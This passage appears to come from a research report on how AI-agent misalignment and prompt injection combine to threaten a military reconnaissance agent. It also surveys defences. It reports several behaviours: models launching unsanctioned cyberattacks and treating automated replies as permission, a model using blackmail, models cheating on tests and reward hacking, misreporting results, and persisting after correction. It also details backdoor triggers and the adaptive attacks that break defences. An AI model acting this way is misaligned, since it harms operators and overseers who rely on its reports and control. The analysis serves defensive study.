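| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

According to Help Net Security, AISI then tightened the instructions to confine the agent to a named set of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so vague instructions don't fully explain its behaviour. It also often requested permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. An agent at a busy headquarters would receive many similar replies.

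A model has to be able to complete an attack before it can appear in the table, so the table doesn't simply rank how badly disposed the three models are. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a separate AISI exercise in which models had to break into a well-defended simulated company network, this time as their assigned task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Some of the gap between 29.2 and 6.3 per cent may therefore reflect skill. Skill probably doesn't explain all of it, because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions of any kind at a higher rate than the older models. Even where skill does explain the gap, that offers an operator little reassurance, since a weak model that is safe partly because its attacks fail can become dangerous after an upgrade without any change in what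 it is inclined to do.

### The realism objection

Many people doubt that results like these can teach us much about ordinary use. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called AISI's July incident "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* adds that neither model is commercially available in the configuration that AISI tested. Similarly, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on the company's production systems would have detected the activity in its own case as unsafe.

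This part of the objection is fair for a clerk's assistant on GenAI.mil. It is much less convincing for a military cyber unit, which needs a model that will attack networks and may well want something close to AISI's configuration. Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes in the same report that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack.

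Another objection is that the cyber tests gave models an incentive to cheat. Each had a definite goal, such as obtaining a hidden piece of data that proved a successful break-in, and a model that has learned to reach such goals will naturally look for short cuts. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which suggests that tests of this kind encourage cheating. An agent that summarises cables has no such goal, but the brigade's agent has something close to one, because it has been ordered to find the battery and a report that says "found" ends the job. If the battery has left the area, the agent's task is impossible, much like the task given to the agents that started the trouble at OpenAI.

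Models may also behave differently because they suspect that a situation is artificial. AISI names this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra result and thinks it may have caused some of the attacks, since attacking an imaginary developer hurts nobody. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs in which its reasoning described the situation as real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it described a test. Artificial tests can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is, so simply lowering the measured rates does not correct for the effect.

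Sometimes the model has been given false information about where it is. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests whose instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. The instructions were wrong because the tests had been misconfigured. To look for more cases, the company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic search had flagged for signs of internet access, and it found no others as serious. This is the best available evidence that serious misconduct is rare, but it comes from the developer, relies on the developer's own model as the reviewer, and covers only conduct that leaves traces of internet access.

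Developers' own ratings are generally more favourable than outside tests. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its alignment evaluations show that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found the reverse for supply-chain attacks. Both can be right, because OpenAI evaluated a broad range of situations and AISI deliberately tested one known weakness. A good average can therefore hide a bad result in the situation that matters to a buyer. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

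The objection is a sound reason not to apply the 96 or 29.2 per cent figure to a fielded system, but it does not show that the true rate is close to zero. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI took place on live networks, and the people running those tests had neither requested nor expected the attacks.

### Propensity in a military setting

None of this work measured misalignment in a military task. The Vals AI study of drone images came closest in subject, but it measured whether models would comply with a user's request, not whether they would depart from one. Almost all the evidence on misaligned agents comes from cybersecurity tests and a fictional office. No published figure can be used to estimate how likely the brigade's agent is to behave in misaligned ways, so a commander who wants that estimate will need to have the agent tested.

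A clean service record would take a long time to provide strong evidence that an agent behaves well. If an agent completes 100 missions without misconduct, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because an agent that misbehaves in 3 per cent of missions has roughly a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 cleanly (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). This estimate assumes that the missions are similar and that someone would have noticed any misconduct. The second assumption is doubtful when the misconduct is a false report, such as one about an empty quarry.

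The conditions under which models have misbehaved are a better guide than the percentages. In the cyber cases, the task was very hard or impossible, success had a definite test, the agent could keep trying for hours, and no human gave a clear answer about what was off limits. A reconnaissance mission can easily meet all four conditions. This evidence suggests that an agent is more likely to cut corners to get the result it was ordered to produce, and then misreport how it did so, than to set out to betray its army. This is an inference from other kinds of work, and it could be wrong in either direction once someone tests military agents on military tasks.

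## How the two threats can combine

When a brigade's agent is both misaligned and under attack, the two problems may be separate. The brigade could then work on each one alone and add up the harm that remained. The joint threat needs its own treatment only if one problem makes the other worse. Engineers can find that out only by comparing the harm in four cases: neither problem, misalignment alone, attack alone, and both together.

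### Four cases

The agent's model is either sound or misaligned, and the material it reads is either clean or hostile. The letters in the table stand for the share of missions in which the agent causes a particular harm, such as leaving the artillery battery unobserved.

| | Clean inputs | Hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | The drone searches the quarry and fails only through ordinary error (z) | The enemy's message sends the drone north (b) |
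| Misaligned model | The drone drifts to the trucks on the road (a) | Both problems are present (c) |

To measure the four rates, engineers would run the same simulated missions in every case, changing only the model or the hostile messages. Most existing research covers one case at a time. Participants in the public injection competition attacked ordinary commercial models, so their results roughly measure b if those models are sound. AISI's cyber tests roughly measure a, but nobody can calculate c from these two results.

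Even the sound row needs careful interpretation, because text alone can make certain models act as though they were misaligned. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed models eight pieces of bad advice about money or extreme sports and then asked 64 questions, most on other subjects. A Gemini model gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as examples of how the assistant answers than when it appeared as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1 per cent. Several other models showed no difference between the two formats.

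Unpleasant material did little harm as long as it looked like evidence, which is fairly reassuring if an agent has to read enemy papers all day. But when the researchers also asked the Gemini model to carry on in the style of the documents, its rate rose from 0 to 68 per cent. Engineers comparing a sound model with a misaligned one therefore have to give both exactly the same hostile text. Otherwise they may blame misalignment for behaviour that the text could have caused in a sound model.

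### What independence predicts

Suppose that misalignment alone causes the harm in a share a of missions, and hostile input alone causes it in a share b. If the two act independently, a mission escapes harm only by escaping both, which happens with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The expected rate of harm is therefore:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a at 1 per cent and b at 2 per cent, this gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298, or 2.98 per cent. Interaction is whatever the measured rate adds to that:

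interaction = c − [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If c were 12 per cent, about 9 percentage points of that, or three-quarters of the harm, would come from the interaction between the two threats.

If the two threats act separately, their combined failure rate can be at most 3 per cent, which would happen if their failures never fell on the same mission. The figure of 2.98 per cent is already close to that limit. A true rate well above 3 per cent means that one threat has changed how the other works.

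A sound agent with clean inputs also fails now and then, so a and b both include those ordinary errors and the formula counts them twice. Dividing (1 − a)(1 − b) by (1 − z) corrects this. With z at 0.5 per cent, the prediction falls from 2.98 to about 2.49 per cent. Small rates are also hard to tell apart over 100 missions. An agent with a true rate of 2.98 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of causing harm six or more times, so an apparent doubling would be weak evidence of interaction.

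One threat can also weaken the other. For example, a model bent on photographing trucks might ignore a planted order to leave them. If hostile messages already succeed every time, misalignment can't raise their success rate, so a test on a poorly defended agent may miss an interaction that would appear on a well-defended one.

### Five routes

There are at least five ways in which one threat could make the other worse. The evidence for them is very uneven.

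| Route | What the enemy does | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden tendency appears | Sends messages or sets out decoys | Changes its conduct when it meets a certain cue | Measured in chat models with harmless cues; inferred for enemy content |
| Hostile requests meet less resistance | Plants instructions | Gives its operators' orders too little weight | Measured with planted flaws; inferred for misalignment that arose in training |
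| Corrections fail | Sends false reports | Treats them as grounds for carrying on | Speculative |
| Misconduct gets an innocent explanation | Leaves traces of an attack | Misbehaves in the same period for its own reasons | Inferred |
| Hostile content spreads | Gets content into the agent's context | Passes it on to people or other agents | Described for a planted backdoor; otherwise speculative |

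None of these requires the model and the enemy to cooperate, or even to be aware of each other. The enemy spreads lies and decoys as armies normally do, and the model helps it by following a tendency picked up in training.

### A hidden tendency appears

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a narrower set of examples. This can leave a tendency that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

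They found the same pattern with insecure code. After fine-tuning on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 looked well behaved in the standard test. But when they were instructed to format their answers like code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 per cent.

Another of their experiments nearly fills all four cells of the table. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on requests for insecure code in which users said they had a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. For a version fine-tuned on secure code, the rate was near zero with and without the note. If the effects of the insecure-code training and the note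 were independent, the rate with both would be near zero, so nearly all of the 7.1 per cent is interaction.

However, the cue in that experiment was an ordinary prompt, and no enemy was involved. The effect was also much weaker in GPT-4o, at only 0.3 per cent. The researchers counted bad answers to questions such as how to make a quick buck, which are quite different from an agent misusing its tools.

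It remains unclear whether further training removes such tendencies or mostly hides them. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 harmless examples. It then looked aligned in their standard test, but with the code-like format a small share of its answers (0.41 per cent) was still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format.

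An enemy might set off a tendency like this unintentionally. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an agent that learned to play a computer game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin appeared elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went right. It had learned the wrong goal, and nobody could see this until conditions changed.

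Much of what an enemy does in war changes the conditions in which an agent operates. The brigade's agent prefers trucks, which does little harm when the northern road is empty. If the enemy parks old trucks there to fool human observers, the decoys may also draw the agent's drone, even if the enemy doesn't know the agent exists. CNAS argues that latent misalignment may surface more readily amid friction and deception, especially when adversaries set out to disrupt AI systems, but acknowledges that there has been only limited research on whether military settings affect a model's propensity to misbehave.

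### Hostile requests meet less resistance

The largest measured effects come from models that researchers had deliberately damaged. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (October 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues took three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) and trained each on 100,000 examples. They had tampered with 2 per cent of the examples, so the models learned to obey any instruction accompanied by a particular trigger phrase. They then added several defences, including SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer its user's instruction to a planted one.

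The main test used 500 samples in which a document contained an instruction to output the address of a phishing site. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the model did so. The ranges cover five common injection styles.

| Planted instruction | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defence | 96.0–100 | 5.8–71.2 | 25.8–100 |
| No trigger, SecAlign | 0–0.4 | 0–0.4 | 0 |
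| Trigger, no defence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trigger, SecAlign | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

With SecAlign in place, injections almost always worked if they contained the trigger and almost never worked otherwise. On the undefended Qwen model, ordinary injections already succeeded so often that the trigger could add very little, and the backdoor's effect became visible only with the defence in place.

But all of these rates come from models that carried the backdoor. Chen and colleagues used clean models only to check general knowledge, where the backdoor lowered scores by at most half a percentage point. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of hostile text on the same backdoored models and leaves the two cases with a sound model untested. A clean model trained with SecAlign would probably ignore the trigger, since it was never trained to respond to the phrase. If so, the interaction would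 be close to 98 points. That assumption is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

The effect varied more in other tests. SecAlign cut the attack's success rate on the Mistral model to 50 per cent when the planted instruction was to write an advertisement. When only 0.1 per cent of the training examples had been tampered with, the success rate on the Qwen phishing task fell to around 70 per cent, and a related defence reduced it to about 7 per cent.

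Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, gave copies of the same model either clean or tampered alignment training, the stage that is supposed to make a model helpful and harmless, and then attacked both copies in the same way. They scored the attacks from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the model completed the planted task correctly and neglected its user's task. On Llama-3-8B, the average score was 0.39 after clean training and 0.66 after tampered training. With a second set of training data, the scores were 0.37 and 0.70. All four open models in the main test became more vulnerable after tampered training, with scores rising by between 0.06 and 0.33.

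A model can't carry out a planted task if nobody has planted one, so a is effectively zero here. If the two threats were independent, the score would therefore be the same as the clean score. The rise of 0.27 or 0.33 on Llama-3-8B comes from their interaction. This flaw also has no fixed trigger and makes the model generally more likely to follow injected instructions, so it is closer to a disposition than a backdoor is. General test scores hardly changed, so an army that tested only general ability would not notice the flaw.

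*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also combines the two threats in agents that use tools. In the training examples, an agent carries out an injected task when its standing instructions contain a particular detail, such as the user's location. Someone reading the log might not find that detail suspicious.

### Why a planted flaw is only a stand-in

A model with a backdoor pursues something its operators never intended, so it counts as misaligned in the sense used here. But it is a poor guide to misalignment that arose in training.

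The attacker chose both the trigger and the response, and trained the model until the trigger reliably produced the response. Dubiński and colleagues describe conditional misalignment as resembling a backdoor that the model learned by accident, but their cues released a broad mixture of bad advice, extreme opinions and deception. An enemy would have trouble using that to send a drone to a particular wood. The cues also released this behaviour far less often, at a rate of 7.1 per cent in the experiment with the clean control, compared with about 98 per cent for the planted trigger.

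The backdoored models also had no aim of their own and obeyed whatever came with the trigger. A model that prefers trucks, by contrast, may resist an enemy's order that conflicts with that preference as readily as it neglects its officers' orders. The backdoor results therefore show that a hidden flaw can defeat a defence that otherwise works, but they are weak evidence of how often an accidental flaw would do so.

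The best evidence on flaws that nobody planted comes from research on reward hacking that Anthropic published in November 2025. According to CNAS, it found that models that learn to reward hack in one context can become more prone to sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious activities elsewhere. The cooperation is the most relevant to the joint threat, because a model that cooperates with malicious people may be less likely to refuse an enemy.

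Dubiński and colleagues report that, after ordinary safety training, the misalignment in Anthropic's work disappeared in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests that gave the model an agent's tasks. They also report that Anthropic reduced the spread of misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that cheating was no longer linked to breaking the rules. The company has begun using this technique to train Claude. A buyer should therefore not assume that every model that has learned to cheat will also help an enemy.

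OpenAI's results were milder. In the study by Wang and colleagues, models that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. The two companies trained different models in different ways, so both results may be right.

Neither result directly addresses the brigade's problem, because agreeing to help a malicious person is different from obeying a sentence buried in an intercepted message. The model may never identify that sentence as a request from anybody. A model could become worse at refusing harmful requests without becoming worse at telling data from orders. The claim that this kind of misalignment makes an agent easier to hijack is an inference until somebody tests reward-hacking models and sound ones against the same injections.

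Armed forces might also create the weakness themselves. Commercial models refuse some requests that are routine in an army, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) raises the possibility that a defence ministry, by fine-tuning a model to refuse less, could inadvertently produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Wang and colleagues give some reason to think this isn't automatic. They found that a version of GPT-4o that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests behaved badly in a few narrow areas but showed no general misalignment. However, when they used reinforcement learning to reward models for incorrect answers, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the standard one. Removing refusals may therefore do little harm by itself but leave a model less protected against faults in later training.

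### Corrections fail

Suppose an officer sees the drone circling over the road and orders it back to the quarry. The enemy then sends a false report that the trucks are carrying the battery's ammunition. An aligned agent might believe the report, but it would still return to the quarry and tell the officer what it had read. An agent that already favours trucks could treat the report as a good reason to stay, and the officer would then lose control of the drone.

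The evidence that false data makes a misaligned model more resistant to correction is indirect. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued its attack after learning that the target was a real person, so at least one model has persisted despite a clear correction. CNAS writes that a misaligned system is more likely than a merely unreliable one to counteract attempts to correct it. But neither measured the effect of false data on this resistance. False data may add little if a model already readily finds its own excuses for ignoring correction.

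Engineers could test this fairly easily. They would give an aligned agent and a misaligned one the same correction, with and without the same false report, and count how often each complied. If the report reduced compliance by 2 percentage points in the aligned agent and by 20 in the misaligned one, that would show that the two threats can combine in this way.

### Misconduct gets an innocent explanation

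If investigators blame an injected message for a diversion that the model would have made anyway, the brigade keeps using the misaligned agent and the damage grows. A single mistake of this kind does little damage by itself, since the drone has already gone to the wrong place.

Suppose that the agent diverts the drone for its own reasons in 1 per cent of missions, and that the brigade will withdraw the agent after two unexplained diversions. On average, that takes 200 missions. If hostile messages give staff a ready explanation for half of the diversions, it takes 400 missions, and the agent causes four diversions instead of two. The rate per mission is still 1 per cent, so engineers would find the interaction only if they applied the formula to a whole campaign.

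Staff can also make the opposite mistake. Once they know that their agent tends to favor trucks, they may blame a successful injection on that habit and leave the enemy's channel open. This route is an inference from how investigations work. It doesn't require experimental evidence that the model intends to hide behind the attack, because blaming the attack protects the model whether or not it intends this.

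### Hostile content spreads

An aligned agent that receives the enemy's claim that there is a battery in the wood can pass it on with a note that it came from an intercept. A misaligned agent that learned to value confirmed sightings might drop the note, because "battery in the wood" looks more like a confirmed sighting than "enemy message claims battery in the wood". The next officer or agent would then not know that the claim came from the enemy, and would have less reason to doubt it.

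*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a related attack on agents that carry a backdoor. A hostile server's replies contain suggestions that lead the agent to ask its user follow-up questions, which draw out more private information. The user sees only questions from a familiar assistant. This makes it plausible that an enemy could influence a person through an agent with a planted flaw. It remains speculation that an enemy could do the same through a model that became misaligned without tampering, or that the influence could spread from one agent to another.

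### How compromise and misalignment overlap

CNAS treats compromise by an adversary and misalignment as separate but overlapping problems. A compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools can detect and reduce both problems. But misalignment can also emerge from training without an adversary, and it may get worse as a system becomes more capable. For example, if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, making it more capable may only make it better at finding them.

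Misalignment and hostile inputs can cause similar behaviour. This similarity is useful when an officer only needs to stop the agent, since the same switch grounds the drone in either case. It is much less useful for deciding what to repair, because a brigade that finds one cause may stop looking for the other.

The different origins of the two threats matter even more when the threats combine. A misaligned tendency remains after the enemy's channel is closed, and it is present wherever the army installs the model. Upgrading the model could reduce the threat from hostile inputs by making the agent better at spotting forged messages, but increase the threat from misalignment by making it more effective at pursuing trucks.

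### What the enemy would need to know

An enemy may lack the knowledge it needs to exploit an agent's misalignment. Developers struggle to find hidden tendencies in their own models, and an enemy should find it even harder. In some support of this, Dubiński and colleagues think that someone testing a model without knowing its misaligned training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching through all possible cues may be impractical.

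But only one of the five routes depends on such knowledge, and only when the enemy wants to trigger a hidden tendency on purpose. An enemy that plants ordinary instructions benefits from a compliant model even without knowing that the model is compliant. Its attacks can also happen to provide an innocent explanation for the model's misconduct.

Cues can also turn up by accident. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a persona that training had mostly suppressed came back in response to prompts that shared only a few words with a training prompt, and even in response to instructions forbidding it. If one enemy message in a thousand happened to contain a working cue, an agent that read 500 enemy messages in a day would have about a 39 per cent chance of encountering a cue that day, although this wouldn't guarantee misconduct.

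An enemy searching for a cue needs a copy of the model to examine. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports tests of a detection method on openly released models with backdoors. In one model, the trigger was a marker built around the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest, and an investigator would have learned from them roughly where to look, but none of them set off the backdoor.

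*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and is not guaranteed to find them. Both tools are meant for defenders, but they would work equally well for an enemy with the same access. Both look for planted triggers, which are probably easier to find than the scattered cues that accidental training leaves.

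Captured equipment would help the enemy most if the model ran on it. An agent for a unit that has lost contact with headquarters may need to run on a computer the unit carries, and an enemy who captured that computer could examine the model for months. If the enemy captured a terminal that only connects to a distant data centre, they could ask the model some questions before somebody cut off access. These cases are hypothetical and inferred from how such systems work.

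If the army builds its agent on an openly available model, the enemy can download the original and study it. What it learns may not apply to the army's version, because fine-tuning can add or suppress tendencies. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the same recipe, changing only the random element in training. The share of answers in which one harmless-looking prompt revived the suppressed persona ranged from zero to 90 per cent, depending on the model. So even an enemy that knew the army's exact training recipe might rehearse its attacks on a copy with different weaknesses. The danger is greatest when an army uses an open model without modifying it.

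Without a copy, the enemy could still test cues by sending messages and watching the drone, but this would be slow. If a correct cue worked 7.1 per cent of the time, the enemy would have to try each candidate cue about 41 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. Testing a thousand candidates would take about 41,000 messages, even if the enemy could always tell when one had worked.

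## Which defences still hold when both threats are present

Suppose the brigade buys a filter that stopped nearly every planted instruction in its tests, and puts it in front of a model that passed its developer's alignment tests. If the model nevertheless prefers trucks and the enemy is writing to it, neither test result shows how the pair will perform. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers show that a defence works under stated assumptions.
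2. Tests of input-side defences usually assume a model that is not working against its operator.
3. Model-side checks often assume trustworthy evidence.
4. The joint threat breaks both assumptions at once.

So success against each threat separately does not show that the defences will work when both are present, though they may. A filter, for example, may delete planted text just as reliably when the model behind it is misaligned. Researchers have measured how far a defence lowers b, the harm from hostile inputs to an ordinary model, and developers have tried to estimate a, the harm from misalignment alone. Apart from the experiments on planted backdoors, there is hardly any evidence about how much harm remains with a defence in place when both threats are present (c), and it could be low.

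### What the threat models leave out

Security papers normally include a threat model, which lists what the attacker can do and what the defender may assume. The 2026 papers on prompt injection make much the same assumptions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) adopts what it calls the standard threat model, in which the attacker cannot change the model's weights (its parameters) or the software that runs the agent. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the adversary "cannot modify the model parameters". *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rules out changes to "the user input, the system prompt, or the model weights", where the system prompt is the agent's standing instructions. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) also excludes poisoned training data, and *AgentSentry* (2026) also excludes "collusion by the model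 provider".

Most of this work also treats the user as reliable, though *Beyond Handcrafted Security* includes a scenario in which the attacker writes the agent's task. *LocalAlign* (2026) gives the attacker full control of the data but none over the system prompt or the user's command. *CounterSteer* (2026) assumes a benign user, *ReasAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that "user instructions are always trusted", and *PlanGuard* (2026) calls the user's instruction "the absolute root of trust". *PlanGuard* also covers only unauthorised actions, not misinformation, so the lie about the battery in the wood is outside its scope.

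Most of these sentences restrict the attacker rather than the model, and a model that became misaligned in ordinary training, without any tampering, violates none of them. But the researchers ran their experiments on ordinary models and scored a defence by whether the agent ignored the planted task and finished the user's, so the second premise is mainly about what they tested.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It treats the agent as an "untrusted guest" and checks each tool call with a separate component that never sees the raw external text. In tests, attacks succeeded 0.65 per cent of the time, and the agents completed only 1.45 per cent less of their work. But the agent is untrusted because planted text may have steered it, and the threat model excludes adversaries who can modify the agent.

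The evidence for the third premise is thinner and comes mostly from one developer. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) assesses sabotage by its models but leaves out cases in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a later report that also focused on actions that models took largely by themselves. Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection separately. The system card it published with Claude Opus 5 summarises the model's robustness to injection and its alignment under different headings.

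Surveys show the same division. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, sort attackers into outsiders, users and insiders, and count someone who plants a backdoor as an insider. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and labelled the threats covered in each. They warn that when a study has several labels, its researchers did not necessarily test those conditions together. They also found little testing of defences against attackers who adapt to them.

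### Training a model to put orders first

StruQ, an early defence of this kind, puts orders and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow instructions only from the orders channel. SecAlign adds preference training. Each training example has an instruction planted in its data and two answers, one that does the user's task and one that does the planted task. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. A successor, Meta-SecAlign, also gives untrusted data its own message type.

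Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a weakness in this recipe. To keep the model useful, the training discourages it from moving far from the original model's answers, including that model's answers to injected text. Those are the insecure answers that the training is supposed to remove. Chen and colleagues instead define an ideal model that answers an injected input exactly as the original model would have answered the clean version:

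π_ideal(answer | injected input) = π_original(answer | clean input)

Here π is the probability that a model gives a given answer. The developers have the original model and the clean version of every training example, so they can calculate the right-hand side and train towards it. They also train on stronger attacks, which they find by trying 240 variants of each planted instruction and keeping the most effective.

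They tested the result on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks for agents, using an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| AgentDojo result | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Cases broken within 800 tailored attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The middle row covers only 80 cases, but it shows that a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Meta-SecAlign looked almost perfect until the attacker could keep revising its attacks. The improvement also took fairly little computing. Training a small model and generating the attacks took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips, and reusing those attacks to train the larger model took seven hours on eight.

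Under the joint threat, the misalignment would remain, because the target in the equation is whatever the original model would have done with clean inputs. If that model would have sent the drone to the trucks, perfect training produces a model that ignores the enemy's message and still sends the drone there. At best, the defence lowers c to a. It may not achieve even that, because the learned priority sits in the same parameters as the misalignment, and a planted backdoor raised the success rate of attacks on SecAlign from almost zero to about 98 per cent. Nobody knows whether misalignment that arose in training would do similar damage.

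This defence also needs reliable labels. Chen and colleagues assume that somebody has already told the agent which inputs to trust. Labelling an intercepted enemy transmission is easy, but it is harder to label a report from a neighbouring battalion that repeats what the transmission said.

Strict obedience to the labels also makes a model less useful. Li and colleagues used a benchmark in which most tasks include helpful instructions inside the external data. Meta-SecAlign gave useful answers to 56.4 per cent of the requests, compared with 78.2 per cent for an undefended model, and attacks still succeeded 74.4 per cent of the time. In one example, a user asked the model to complete the tasks in an email, and it replied that it could see none, although the email plainly contained one. ReasAlign, which trains a model to reason about conflicting instructions before it answers, reached 94.6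 per cent on the same requests, with an attack success rate of 3.6 per cent. An agent that has to act on requests forwarded between units would need something closer to ReasAlign.

### Filters and detectors

A filter checks text before the agent reads it, and either removes the suspicious part or stops the task. Most filters are small language models trained on examples of prompt injections. Other detectors examine the agent's own model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two that analyse attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input, to see whether the model is giving too much weight to untrusted passages.

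Ying and colleagues tested a widely available filter on AgentDojo. It cut the success rate of their most effective attack from 45.1 to 3.6 per cent. But it also kept stopping harmless work, so when nobody was attacking, the agent's completion rate fell from 85 to 40 per cent. When the attacker was the user, the same filter let 82 to 97 per cent of attacks succeed, depending on the style of attack. A brigade whose agent completed fewer than half its searches would probably switch the filter off.

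Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker knows the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work in which researchers attacked twelve published defences, including filters and specially trained models. Most had been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the researchers broke most of the twelve more than 90 per cent of the time.

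Misalignment doesn't obviously make a filter worse at recognising planted text, so its measured success may well carry over to a misaligned agent. But the filter does not prevent the agent's own misconduct. If it inspects only incoming messages, it will also miss any enemy claim that the agent has already copied into its notes.

### Tracing an action to its cause

He and colleagues built a system that checks why an agent proposed a tool call before the call goes through. It reruns the agent from the same point in its history, but with the external material rewritten to weaken anything that works as a command while keeping the facts. If the agent still proposes roughly the same call, the system treats it as supported by the user's request and allows it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the system treats it as the product of an injection.

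None of the fixed attacks succeeded. Attackers with full knowledge of the system succeeded in 6.6 per cent of cases on Gemini 2.5. Rival defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed against such attackers in 29.5 to 82.0 per cent of cases. Agents completed about 3 per cent less of their harmless work and used about twice as much text.

The method recognises two possible causes of a call, the user's request and the external data, but a misaligned model is a third. Suppose the agent proposes to send the drone to the northern road because it prefers trucks. It proposes the same flight when the enemy's commands are weakened, so the system attributes the flight to the officer's order and lets the call pass. The enemy's decoys would probably pass as well, because the rewriting keeps facts, such as the presence of a row of parked trucks. This follows from the design, and running the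 test on an agent trained to prefer trucks would be an easy way to check it.

A related defence called MELON might do better by accident. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes MELON as hiding the user's request and raising an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls. A misaligned agent that heads for trucks whatever its orders are could set off that alarm. The drone would then stop, although the staff would record an enemy attack and look for a message that did not exist.

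### Rules enforced outside the model

Another group of defences puts an ordinary program between the agent and its tools. The program checks every proposed call against a written policy and blocks any call the policy forbids, whatever led the model to propose it. Security engineers have used such gates since the 1970s. Some gates also apply an integrity rule, under which a process that has read untrustworthy data may no longer authorise an important action without approval from a trusted source.

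Narisetty and colleagues tested one of these gates, Progent, on a small open model. Averaged over three kinds of office work, it cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. But the agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack, 27.1 per cent instead of 45.2 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Narisetty and colleagues caution that their attack may have been weak. In one of the three kinds of work, no attack had succeeded even without the gate.

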